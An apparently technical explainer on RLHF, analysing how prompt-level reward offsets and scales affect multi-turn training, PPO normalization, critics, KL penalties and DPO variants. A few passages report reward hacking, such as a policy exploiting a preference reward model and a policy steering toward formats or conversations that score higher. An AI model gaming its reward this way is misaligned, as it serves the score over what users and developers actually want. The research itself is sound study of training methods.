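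Baselines can't remove this effect. Subtracting the average of D from the first turn's reward leaves the differences between first answers. An accurate critic would predict more reward for the conversation about recipes, so the answer that led there would get credit for it. Subtracting the total rewards of two conversations sampled from the same opening, as a multi-turn version of P3O might do, also fails if the conversations reach different second prompts.

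Developers already train this way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy writes up to four replies to a simulated patient. A preference reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and training uses the mean of the scores. With four replies, each offset enters at a quarter of its size, but the policy can still gain by steering the conversation towards high offsets. Taking the mean avoids one problem with a sum, which would reward the policy for prolonging the conversation when offsets are positive. The policy exploited the reward model by repeating the same patterns as in single-turn training. This failure is separate from steering, which the experiment did not measure.

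Other training setups avoid the problem. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the common practice of training only on the last reply of a recorded conversation and treating all earlier turns as fixed context. The policy then has no influence over its prompts, so the offsets cancel, but it isn't trained to continue conversations it has shaped. Alternatively, a reward model trained on comparisons between conversations with the same opening could score whole conversations. Its offset would depend only on the opening, which the policy doesn't influence.

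DPO has a related problem with multi-turn conversations. With single responses, the normalizing term log Z(x) cancels between the preferred and rejected answers because both have the same prompt. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) notes that this term no longer cancels between two multi-turn conversations. Their histories differ after the first turn, and each history has its own normalizing constant.

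### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied which additions to a reward are safe. They often speed up learning by adding rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In one case, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting the reward.

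Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known failures of this kind come from rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form for a move from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state that is zero once the episode has ended. With γ = 1, the additions along an episode sum to minus the potential of its first state, because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is therefore the same whatever the policy does.

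A prompt offset has this form if the conversation ends after one response. Setting Φ(x) = −δ(x), with a potential of zero at the end, adds exactly δ(x) to the reward. With two replies, the same potential would add δ(x₁) − γδ(x₂) to the first turn's reward. The reward model adds δ(x₁) but leaves out −γδ(x₂), the term that would cancel the policy's gain from reaching a second prompt with a high offset. Subtracting γδ(x₂) by hand would solve the problem, but δ is unknown.

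*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other addition may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof assumes a condition on the environment's transitions. An offset can still be harmless in some conversations. For example, the optimal policy stays the same if all first answers lead to the same average offset.

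Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare how much ambiguity a source of data leaves in a reward with how much is acceptable for a given use of that reward. The data suffice if all rewards consistent with them give the same result in that use. They prove that comparisons of complete trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions) determine the reward up to potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, apart from rewards for transitions that can never occur. That shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm in this setting.

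The theorem by Skalse and colleagues assumes unlimited data, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and comparisons between any two trajectories, including ones with different starting states. RLHF labels usually compare replies to a single history, so they leave a separate constant undetermined for each history. With one reply per conversation, these constants don't change the optimal policy. With several replies, the optimal policy is unaffected only if the constants amount to shaping, which the labels don't guarantee. Skalse and colleagues note that which ambiguities in a reward are harmless may depend on the environment where it is used. One example is a reward model that learns from single replies and then scores whole conversations.

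### Operations that offsets affect

Offsets matter even with one reply per prompt if a training method does anything with a score other than average it or subtract another score for the same prompt from it. In the earlier example, the two responses to prompt B scored 7 and 5 under one set of offsets and −3 and −5 under another.

- Nonlinear transformations change the gap between responses by an amount that depends on the offset. Passing the scores through the logistic function gives a gap of 0.006 in the first case and 0.041 in the second. Clipping scores to between −5 and 5 removes the gap in the first case and leaves it at 2 in the second.
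- A threshold can accept or reject all of a prompt's responses because of its offset. If training keeps responses that score above zero, it keeps both responses to B in the first case and neither in the second.
- Selection across prompts favors prompts with high offsets. If prompt A's responses score 2 and 1, keeping the best two of the four responses selects both of B's in the first case and both of A's in the second.

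## What do global normalization and learned critics do with offsets in PPO?

A PPO pipeline changes the reward model's scores several times before they reach the policy. Developers shift the scores, and may also divide them by a standard deviation and clip them. They then subtract the KL penalty, compute advantages by comparing the result with the critic's predictions, and rescale those advantages. Only the critic provides a separate baseline for each prompt, so the other steps can't remove offsets that vary by prompt. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation can also let these offsets change which policy is best.

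### Shifting all scores by one number

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories and summarize articles. They normalized the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's responses to prompts from the whole dataset. They needed this to keep the scale consistent because in some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times during reinforcement learning, each time with a new random final layer.

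Two later OpenAI papers describe only a shift in the rewards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set the mean score of human-written reference summaries to zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, did the same with labelers' example answers, because shifts don't affect the reward model's loss.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the 2020 summarization work. They used the average score of all the reference summaries to set a bias in the reward model's final layer. Their results also show how arbitrary the level of the scores can be. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models with four random seeds, all about 67% accurate, but the models' average scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds, compared with about 1.4 for the scores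 within one model.

A single bias can correct a reward model's overall average but not the differences between prompts. If half the prompts have an offset of +5 and half have −5, the average is already zero, so the bias leaves both offsets unchanged.

The zero point matters when unfinished responses get a fixed score. Training uses only the reward model's output at the token that ends a response, so a response cut off by the length limit has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give these responses −1 regardless of the prompt's offset. That is 6 points below the finished responses if they score about 5, but 4 points above them if they score about −5. For one Reddit post, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the fine-tuned model's finished summary −3.4 and the human reference −1.7, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher than both.

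*PPO Trainer*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the open-source library TRL, recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the unfinished response's score instead. The offset then stays in the score and cancels as usual, though the reward model's training does nothing to make that score meaningful.

### Dividing by one standard deviation

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a common form of global normalization:

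r̄(x, y) = [r(x, y) − μ] / s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the current batch. Other pipelines use moving averages over many batches.

Suppose again that half the prompts have an offset of +5 and half have −5, and that the reward spread on each prompt is 0.5. The variance over all prompts is 5² + 0.5² = 25.25, so the standard deviation s is about 5.0. Dividing by s turns the offsets into ±1 and the spread into 0.1. The offsets are still ten times as large as the spread, so normalization does not make the useful differences easier to detect. Without offsets, s would be 0.5 and the normalized spread would be 1.

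Global normalization does, however, change the size of reward differences relative to the KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues add after normalizing. The optimal policy depends on r̄/β, which equals r/(sβ) apart from a constant, so the KL coefficient in the reward model's original units is sβ. Offsets raise s from 0.5 to 5.0, which makes the penalty weigh ten times as much as it would without them.

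For example, a prompt might have two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy picks the better response 88% of the time if no prompt has an offset, but only 55% of the time if the offsets are ±5. The probability falls even if this prompt's own offset is zero, because s also depends on the other prompts. The earlier proof that offsets don't change the optimal policy doesn't apply here, because it assumed that offsets don't change the differences within each prompt.

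Developers can compensate by lowering β. *ppo norm* (2023) similarly argues that reward normalization is unnecessary because adjusting PPO's other free parameters can have the same effect. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to reach a target KL divergence. Their rule changes β by at most 2% per update, so a tenfold reduction takes at least 114 updates. If β is fixed, a value that worked well with small offsets will be too high with large ones.

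A single β can't compensate if s varies from batch to batch. In a batch that contains only prompts with an offset of +5, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the same reward difference between two responses counts ten times as much as in a mixed batch.

Reward clipping also uses one pair of limits for all prompts, and its effect depends on whether it comes before or after normalization. Clipping raw scores can shrink the gaps between responses' scores on prompts with large offsets. After global normalization, the scores in the example lie close to 1 or −1, so limits of −5 and 5 would rarely change them.

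### How the critic learns offsets

Once the critic has learned a prompt's offset, the offset cancels out of the advantages. The critic can learn it from earlier responses to the same prompt or from similar prompts. Huang and colleagues generated a million responses to 116,722 Reddit posts, so each post came up about 8.6 times on average. Other developers go through their prompts only once. PPO calculates a batch's advantages before it updates the critic on that batch, so what the critic learns from a prompt can help with that prompt only if the prompt comes up again.

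On new prompts, the critic has to infer the offset from the text. This is easy if all coding prompts have an offset of +5 and all cooking prompts have −5. It is harder if the offset depends on details that few prompts share.

The critic also takes time to correct large errors. Huang and colleagues use value clipping, which sets the loss gradient to zero once a prediction has moved 0.2 towards its target within one batch. At that rate, correcting an error of 5 takes about 25 batches.

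*Learning to summarize from human feedback* initialized the critic with the reward model's weights to give it a better start. This makes sense because the reward model already computes the features that determine its offsets. But the copied network's predictions can still be poor, since reward model training uses only the output at the last token. Huang and colleagues show one summary with a final score of 0.65 for which the reward model's outputs at the first six tokens range from −4.5 to −7.0. A critic copied from this model would initially underestimate the reward by at least 5 at those tokens, much as if the prompt had a large offset that the critic hadn't learned.

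### Evidence on critic quality

Nikulkov (2026) measured this problem in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, using reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 84–94% of the time when given two full responses, but only 48–60% of the time when given just the first half of each (chance is 50%).

Nikulkov then added two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. One penalizes the squared difference between the output at each token and the final score, and the other penalizes differences between the outputs at neighboring tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy halfway through the responses rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on full responses barely changed (92.6% versus 92.5%). The first penalty uses the final score as a fixed target, so it trains the model to predict the offset at earlier tokens but not to remove it.

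In PPO, a critic initialized from an ordinary reward model took 20–30 steps of 1,024 responses each to become accurate, while one initialized from the modified model was accurate from the start. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps while an ordinary critic trained gave worse results, because the policy learned nothing from the responses generated in those steps. The modified reward model also worked as a critic without further training. This reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, and the policy reached similar validation scores with 26% less KL divergence.

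The better start did not lead to noticeably better answers. Nikulkov had Gemini 3 Pro compare responses to 1,000 prompts from two policies, the first trained with an ordinary critic and the second with a lightly fine-tuned version of the modified model. It preferred the first policy's responses 34.3% of the time and the second's 33.7%, and the remaining results were ties or depended on the order of the responses. An inaccurate critic at the start of training therefore seems to have done little lasting harm in this setup. But Nikulkov set both γ and λ to 1, so critic errors added noise without biasing the average update. With λ = 0.95, which Huang and colleagues use, unlearned offsets can also favor shorter or longer responses.

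Some developers avoid the critic by using RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out baseline, or GRPO, which normalizes advantages within a group of responses to the same prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL* overview labels the library's PPO trainer experimental, but not its RLOO and GRPO trainers.

### Whitening rewards and advantages

After computing advantages with the critic, PPO usually whitens them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both computed over a minibatch. The KL penalty is already part of the reward by this point, so the division rescales the reward model's score and the penalty by the same factor and doesn't change the balance between them.

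The table shows the example at each stage of the pipeline, assuming that each response is a single action, the critic is accurate, and the policy still matches the reference policy.

| Step | Numbers used | Offsets | Reward spread on each prompt | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | None | ±5 | 0.5 | None |
| Global normalization | One mean and standard deviation | ±1 | 0.1 | None |
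| KL penalty | One coefficient | ±1 | 0.1 | β |
| Critic | One prediction per prompt | 0 | 0.1 | β |
| Advantage whitening | One mean and standard deviation | 0 | 1 | 10β |

The critic removes the offsets, but only after the division has shrunk the reward differences. Whitening restores those differences but also makes the KL penalty ten times larger. If the developers had skipped global normalization, the last row would show a spread of 1 and a KL coefficient of 2β, whether or not there were offsets.

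Whitening doesn't preserve the balance between the reward and the KL penalty in every pipeline. Nikulkov adds the penalty directly to the policy's loss instead of to the reward. Whitening the advantages then rescales only the reward, so the penalty can be too strong until the critic learns the offsets.

Some implementations also whiten the rewards of individual tokens before calculating advantages. Huang and colleagues give code that subtracts the mean m, divides by the standard deviation s and adds m back. A token's reward r becomes r/s + m(1 − 1/s). The second term is the same for every token, so it affects the total reward of longer responses more. For example, if all responses have 50 tokens and score 3, and the KL penalty is zero, the term is about −0.08, and ten more tokens lower a response's total reward by about 0.8. This may be one reason why whitening the rewards led to shorter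 summaries in their experiments. The judge also preferred those summaries less often.

### Learning the expected reward in the reward model

Developers can also remove each prompt's typical score before PPO starts. In the example, this would reduce the standard deviation used in global normalization from 5.0 to 0.5, so the offsets would no longer strengthen the KL penalty. The reward trainer in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* offers the centering penalty from *Helping or Herding?* as an option. Two other methods train the reward model to estimate the expected reward.

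Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, found that their reward model's average scores differed widely among the 61 task types in their data. They warn that a policy may start answering ordinary questions in the style of code because code gets higher scores. This could happen if the reward model gives code a high score whatever the prompt. An offset on coding prompts could not cause it directly, because all answers to a question share that question's offset.

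Their Advantage Model outputs a(x, y) = r(x, y) − e(x), where e(x) is a learned estimate of the policy's expected reward, with a correction for training responses that came from other policies. Its loss for each comparison is

−log σ(a_w − a_l) − log σ(m − a_w) − log σ(m + a_l),

where a_w and a_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and m is 2.5 for every prompt. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two discourage high scores for preferred responses and low scores for rejected ones. For a given gap, they are smallest when the two scores are centered on zero.

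The extra terms also shrink the gaps. If every pair's scores could vary freely, 60% agreement among labelers would give a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.41 under the ordinary loss, and 99% agreement would give 1.63, compared with 4.60. Unanimous labels would give a gap of only 1.67. The Advantage Model therefore changes the prompt scales as well as the offsets.

Peng and colleagues tested it with 7-billion-parameter reward models. On HH-RLHF, accuracy was almost the same as for an ordinary reward model (69.4% versus 69.3%), but the calibration error, the difference between predicted win probabilities and actual win rates, fell from 4.70 to 3.48. On their own Chinese data, the error fell from 5.35 to 3.83. Offsets cancel out of the predicted probabilities, so these improvements must come from the smaller gaps.

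They then trained a 176-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 100 steps and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the starting model. They drew the second test set from the fine-tuning test data to check whether the policy had lost earlier skills.

| | Main test: wins / losses | Earlier skills: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 12.7% / 12.6% | 16.9% / 29.3% |
| Advantage Model | 14.9% / 10.4% | 9.7% / 8.4% |

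Normalizing the ordinary reward model's scores with a moving average did not stabilize training, which suggests that one shared mean and standard deviation were not enough. The 100 steps used 25,600 responses and the training set had 64,364 prompts, so the critic probably saw few prompts twice. Removing offsets in advance should help most when prompts rarely repeat, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of centering from that of the smaller gaps.

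Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their method prompt bias calibration (PBC). A linear layer reads the reward model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before any of the response, and outputs an estimate C(x) of the prompt's average score. The training loss gains the term

η[(r(x, y_w) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_l) − C(x))²], with η = 0.05,

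and PPO then uses r(x, y) − C(x) as the reward. The penalty is smallest when C(x) is the average of the two scores. It then equals η/2 times the squared gap, which doesn't depend on the offset. So C(x) can learn whatever offset the reward model has, but the penalty also shrinks the gaps. If each pair's scores could vary freely, unanimous labels would give a gap of about 2.1.

Wang and colleagues want to correct a bias towards particular formats. If the preference data contain technical articles only where the prompt asks for one, and those prompts have a high offset, the reward model may learn to associate the high offset with the format itself. The policy could then get a higher reward by writing a technical article when the user wanted something else. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary reward model scores a technical article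 slightly above an advertisement (−3.01 versus −3.15), while the PBC model scores the advertisement higher (−4.19 versus −5.76).

This reversal must come from training the reward model with the extra penalty, or from chance differences between training runs. Subtracting C(x) can't explain it, because both responses have the same prompt and so lose the same amount.

The results for PBC alone are mixed. The first five rows below show benchmark scores for Llama-2-7B after PPO, and the last row shows the reward model's accuracy at choosing the better of two chat responses.

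| | Ordinary reward model | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 3.09 | 2.98 |
| Reward model accuracy on chat | 89.7 | 74.0 |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty makes the reward model less accurate, and the subtraction can't explain that drop either. Their best conversation score, 3.67 on MT-Bench, came from a version that also corrects for the reward model's preference for long responses. One could isolate the benefit of removing offsets by training C(x) on top of a finished reward model, without changing that model's scores, and running PPO with and without the subtraction.

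## How does a prompt's reward scale set how far the policy moves?

Removing a prompt's offset leaves its scale unchanged, and the scale affects how far training moves the policy. If the same differences in quality produce score differences three times as large on one prompt as on another, the KL penalty is effectively a third as strong on the first prompt. The policy then moves further from the reference policy on that prompt, even though the KL coefficient β is the same for both.

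### The optimal policy for one prompt

For a single prompt, the best policy maximizes

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

among all policies whose probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

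So log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives the formula used earlier:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Let r(x, y) = a(x)u(x, y), where u is the underlying quality and a(x) is the prompt scale. The exponent r(x, y)/β then equals u(x, y) / [β/a(x)], so multiplying a prompt's rewards by a(x) has the same effect on its optimal policy as dividing β by a(x).

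*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what happens when the reward is rescaled but the KL penalty is not. It studies training that oversamples rewarded responses, which multiplies the reward by a factor α. With α above 1, the intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, because the policy was optimizing a version with a weaker penalty. With α below 1, training leveled off at a much lower reward. Changing the learning rate can't correct this, because it rescales the reward and the penalty together. Changing the penalty coefficient β can, but only if α is the same for every prompt.

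In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Jia, Zhou and colleagues define the sharpness factor as the reward gap divided by β. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with factors of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Larger factors made accuracy level off earlier, while smaller ones slowed learning and gave lower final accuracy. Even a factor of 200 multiplies the odds of a correct response by e²⁰⁰, so the optimal policy was practically the same in all three runs. The differences between runs must come from how training approached that policy.

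### A Gaussian example

Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is the reward spread. The optimal policy multiplies the density of each score s by exp(s/β). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(s − μ)² / (2σ²) + s/β = −(s − μ − σ²/β)² / (2σ²) + constant.

The new scores are also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean that is σ²/β higher. The ratio of the two policies' probabilities depends only on a response's score, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between the two score distributions. For normal distributions of equal width, this is the squared shift divided by 2σ²:

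KL = σ² / (2β²).

Two general results agree with this calculation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal policy's gain in reward on any prompt equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Here both divergences are σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ²/β. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when rewards are Gaussian, a policy with KL divergence K can raise the mean reward by at most σ√(2K), and the optimal policy reaches this limit.

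The table uses β = 1 and measures divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Reward spread | Rise in mean score | Divergence | Reference responses that score above the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.13% |

Suppose response quality has a standard deviation of 1 on each of two prompts, but their reward scales are 1 and 3. Their rewards then have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the prompt with the larger scale accounts for 4.5 of the 5 nats of divergence, or 90%. Quality rises by 1 on the first prompt and by 9/3 = 3 on the second, for a total of 4. Splitting the 5 nats equally would raise quality by √5 ≈ 2.24 on each prompt, for a total of 4.47.

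Divergence can't keep growing with the square of the spread if many responses share the top score. For example, if half of the reference policy's answers to a question are correct and all correct answers score the same, the most the optimal policy can do is answer correctly every time. Its divergence from the reference policy therefore never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large the scale. Real training may also stop short of the optimum. In experiments on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gained substantially less reward than the theoretical limit for their divergence.

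Developers could also estimate the optimal policy's divergence using only responses from the reference policy, and so check before training which prompts will account for most of the divergence. The estimate depends on the average of exp(r/β), which rare high scores can dominate. With a spread of 3 and β = 1, the responses that contribute most to this average score about three standard deviations above the mean. Only about 1 in 740 responses scores higher than that, so a few dozen samples would usually give too low an estimate.

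### One coefficient for every prompt

Developers usually control the divergence averaged over prompts. For a given limit on this average, the score rises most if the divergence is allocated to the prompts where each nat raises the score most. In the Gaussian example, a small increase in divergence at the optimum raises the score by β per nat on every prompt. With β = 1, it raises quality by 1 per nat on the prompt with scale 1 but by only 1/3 per nat on the prompt with scale 3.

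Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusts β to reach a target divergence, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. The controller doesn't change how the divergence is divided between prompts, because it adjusts one β for all of them and the ratio between two prompts' divergences, σ₁²/σ₂², doesn't depend on β. If the target in the example were an average of 0.5 nats instead of 2.5, the controller would raise β to about 2.24. The divergences would fall to 0.1 and 0.9 nats, and the prompt with the larger scale would still account for 90% of the total.

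A single KL coefficient can also restrain the policy on prompts where it has barely moved. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an experiment in which PPO's reward began to fall midway through training under adaptive control of the coefficient. It attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. If a few prompts with large reward scales cause most of the divergence, the controller raises the coefficient, which holds the policy back on every prompt.

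### Should the policy move further where scores are more spread out?

One view is that differences in reward scale are an artifact of how reward models learn, so training over-optimizes some prompts and neglects others. The earlier examples of the misspelled answer about Kentucky's capital and the overlooked drug interaction show how this could happen. If both answers to each prompt are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the correctly spelled answer 99% of the time and the safe medical answer 60% of the time, the same rates at which annotators chose them. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is therefore 0.64 nats on the spelling prompt and 0.02 nats on the medical prompt.

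*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) makes a similar argument about responses that are already good. If one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, their scores differ by 2.3. With β = 1, training then multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten. But a person would see little difference between the two, and the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

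They train instead on log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response. This reduces the factor of ten to 1.01. A response can gain at most log 2 over the reference, so training stops increasing divergence on a prompt once its responses score well above the reference. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every level of divergence. At similar total divergence, it also produced fewer very high and very low scores. Well below the reference score, however, the transformation is almost linear, so the prompt scale still affects how strongly training discourages poor responses.

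The opposing view is that a large scale reflects reliable labels, which justify moving the policy further. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in the reward do more harm as β falls, so a weaker penalty is safer where the reward is more accurate. Hong and colleagues' adaptive scaling follows the same logic by widening the reward gaps for clear preferences, which moves the policy further on them for a given β.

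Better information justifies more divergence, but perhaps not this much more. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in performance. Label noise changes a constant in their guarantee but not this growth rate. Their result is for divergence averaged over all prompts, so applying it to a single prompt is an extrapolation.

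The choice between the two views depends on whether errors in the scores grow along with the scale. Let the score be a(x)u + e, where quality u has a standard deviation of 1 and the independent error e has a standard deviation of ω. If both are Gaussian, the optimal policy raises quality by a(x)/β, at a divergence of (a(x)² + ω²)/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in quality = ρ√(2K), with ρ² = a(x)² / (a(x)² + ω²),

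where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. For a fixed total divergence, the total gain is largest when each prompt's share is proportional to ρ².

| Size of the errors | Best share for the prompt with scale 3 | Share under a common β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| 1 on both prompts | 64% | 83% |
| Equal to the scale (1 and 3) | 50% | 90% |

If errors have the same size on both prompts, the scores on the large-scale prompt are more reliable, and it should get more of the divergence. But a common β still gives it too much, because ρ² can't exceed 1 while the reward spread has no limit. If errors grow in proportion to the scale, as they might when longer training stretches all of a prompt's scores, there is no reason to move the policy further on the large-scale prompt. These figures also assume that a unit of quality matters equally on both prompts.

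### Setting β for each prompt or pair

Setting β(x) = β₀σ(x) directly cancels differences in scale. In the Gaussian case, every prompt then has a divergence of 1/(2β₀²). Rewarding each response by its quantile among the reference policy's responses has a similar effect for other distributions. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues chose their reference scores by training one model to predict a prompt's mean score and another to predict its standard deviation, using 64 responses per prompt. The second model could also provide σ(x). Published methods for varying β mostly use other signals.

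In DPO, the KL penalty coefficient β multiplies the log-probability ratios between the policy and the reference policy in the loss. If a share p of annotators prefers one response to another, the policy fits that preference when the two responses' log-ratios differ by log[p/(1 − p)]/β. For a given p, a higher β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best β depends on how different the two responses in each pair are. On the original HH pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with weaker ones written by another model, a higher β tended to help. Their first rule sets

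β_i = β₀[1 + α(M_i − M₀)],

where M_i is the score gap that the policy currently assigns to pair i, M₀ is a moving average of these gaps, and α controls the size of the adjustment. The rule responds to something close to scale, since a larger fitted gap leads to a higher β.

But when 40% of the pairs had the weaker rejected responses, setting β separately for each pair lowered the win rate from 29.2% with ordinary DPO to 16.8%. Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute this to outliers, whose extreme gaps led to extreme values of β. Setting β from each batch's average gap instead raised the win rate to 34.9%. The full method, which also filters out pairs with unusual gaps, raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the original data from 51.5% to 57.1%. But all pairs in a batch share one β, so the method can't correct for differences in scale between them.

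Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set β for each pair with a method called ε-DPO. It estimates how the policy would change under a slightly higher or lower β by combining the outputs of the current and reference policies. It then lowers β if a lower value would separate the preferred response further from the rejected one, and raises β if a higher value would do so.

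For single-token responses, let z be the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities under the current policy, and z_ref the same quantity under the reference policy. Lowering β to β/(1 + ε) changes z to z + ε(z − z_ref). The test result therefore depends only on whether the current policy favors the preferred response more than the reference policy does. Multiplying the gap z − z_ref by a positive factor doesn't change the result. The algebra is more complicated for longer responses, because the probabilities at each token position have to sum to 1.

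ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small gaps, the opposite of β-DPO. Lee and colleagues argue that this strengthens the training signal on confusing pairs, since a higher β also enlarges the gradient. On Llama-3-Instruct, ε-DPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 46.4%, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for ordinary DPO. They took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so differences in setup may explain part of the gain. That two opposite rules both beat a fixed β also suggests that these benchmarks can't settle which prompts deserve more divergence.

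MallowsPO effectively raises β where the model's output has low entropy, so the adjustment depends on estimated agreement, not on the fitted scores.

Jia and colleagues do not change β. They give each prompt a fixed total reward to divide among its sampled responses. If k responses are correct, each gets a share proportional to 1/k, so the reward for a correct response shrinks as the policy answers the prompt correctly more often. Dividing a fixed total in proportion to score gaps would also cancel the prompt scale, because multiplying all the gaps by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. The method raised accuracy by up to 12.5 percentage points on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems. The main experiments scored answers only as right or wrong, which gives every problem the same scale, so the gains come from adjusting rewards to the success rate.

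## How does reward spread divide a shared policy's learning among prompts?

So far, we have assumed that the policy can reach the optimum for each prompt without affecting any other. But a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. The learning possible in those steps is divided among the prompts, and those with larger score gaps usually get more of it.

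### A policy that can choose freely on every prompt

Suppose first that the policy has separate parameters for each prompt, so an update on one prompt leaves the others unchanged. As in the earlier example with two responses, the better one has probability p = σ(θ), but their scores now differ by g. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward is

g · p(1 − p).

If training takes small steps along this gradient, θ rises from 0 to a given value in time

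(2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)) / g.

Raising p from 50% to 90% therefore takes 13.3/g units of training time, which is 4.5 units for a gap of 2.94 (95% agreement among annotators) and 33 units for a gap of 0.41 (60% agreement). Both prompts eventually reach 90%, so the gap affects only speed. But if training stops when the first prompt reaches 90%, the second has reached only 61%. With a KL penalty, the prompts also have different end points, because a larger reward scale acts like a smaller KL coefficient, but each still reaches its own optimum.

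The reward spread on this prompt is g√(p(1 − p)), so it can be small despite a large gap if the policy rarely produces the better response. Reaching p = 50% takes 108/g units of time if p starts at 1%, and about 10,000/g if it starts at 0.01%. The initial spread is ten times smaller in the second case, but learning takes over ninety times as long. Shrinking the gap by a factor of ten would also make the spread ten times smaller, but learning would take only ten times as long.

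### The effective weight of a prompt

Let f(x) be the share of training samples that come from prompt x, and let r(x, y) = a(x)u(x, y) + δ(x), where u is quality, a(x) the prompt scale and δ(x) the prompt offset. The offset drops out of the expected gradient, which leaves

Σ_x f(x) E_y[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ_x f(x) a(x) ∇E_y[u(x, y)].

The prompt's effective weight is therefore its sampling frequency times its scale, f(x)a(x). Tripling the scale changes the expected reward gradient as much as sampling the prompt three times as often.

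Sampling a prompt three times as often triples the weight of its KL penalty, while tripling its reward scale leaves the penalty unchanged. The extra samples also average out some of the noise in the gradient, whereas a larger scale amplifies the noise along with the signal. GRPO changes the prompts' effective weights by dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

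### One choice for two prompts

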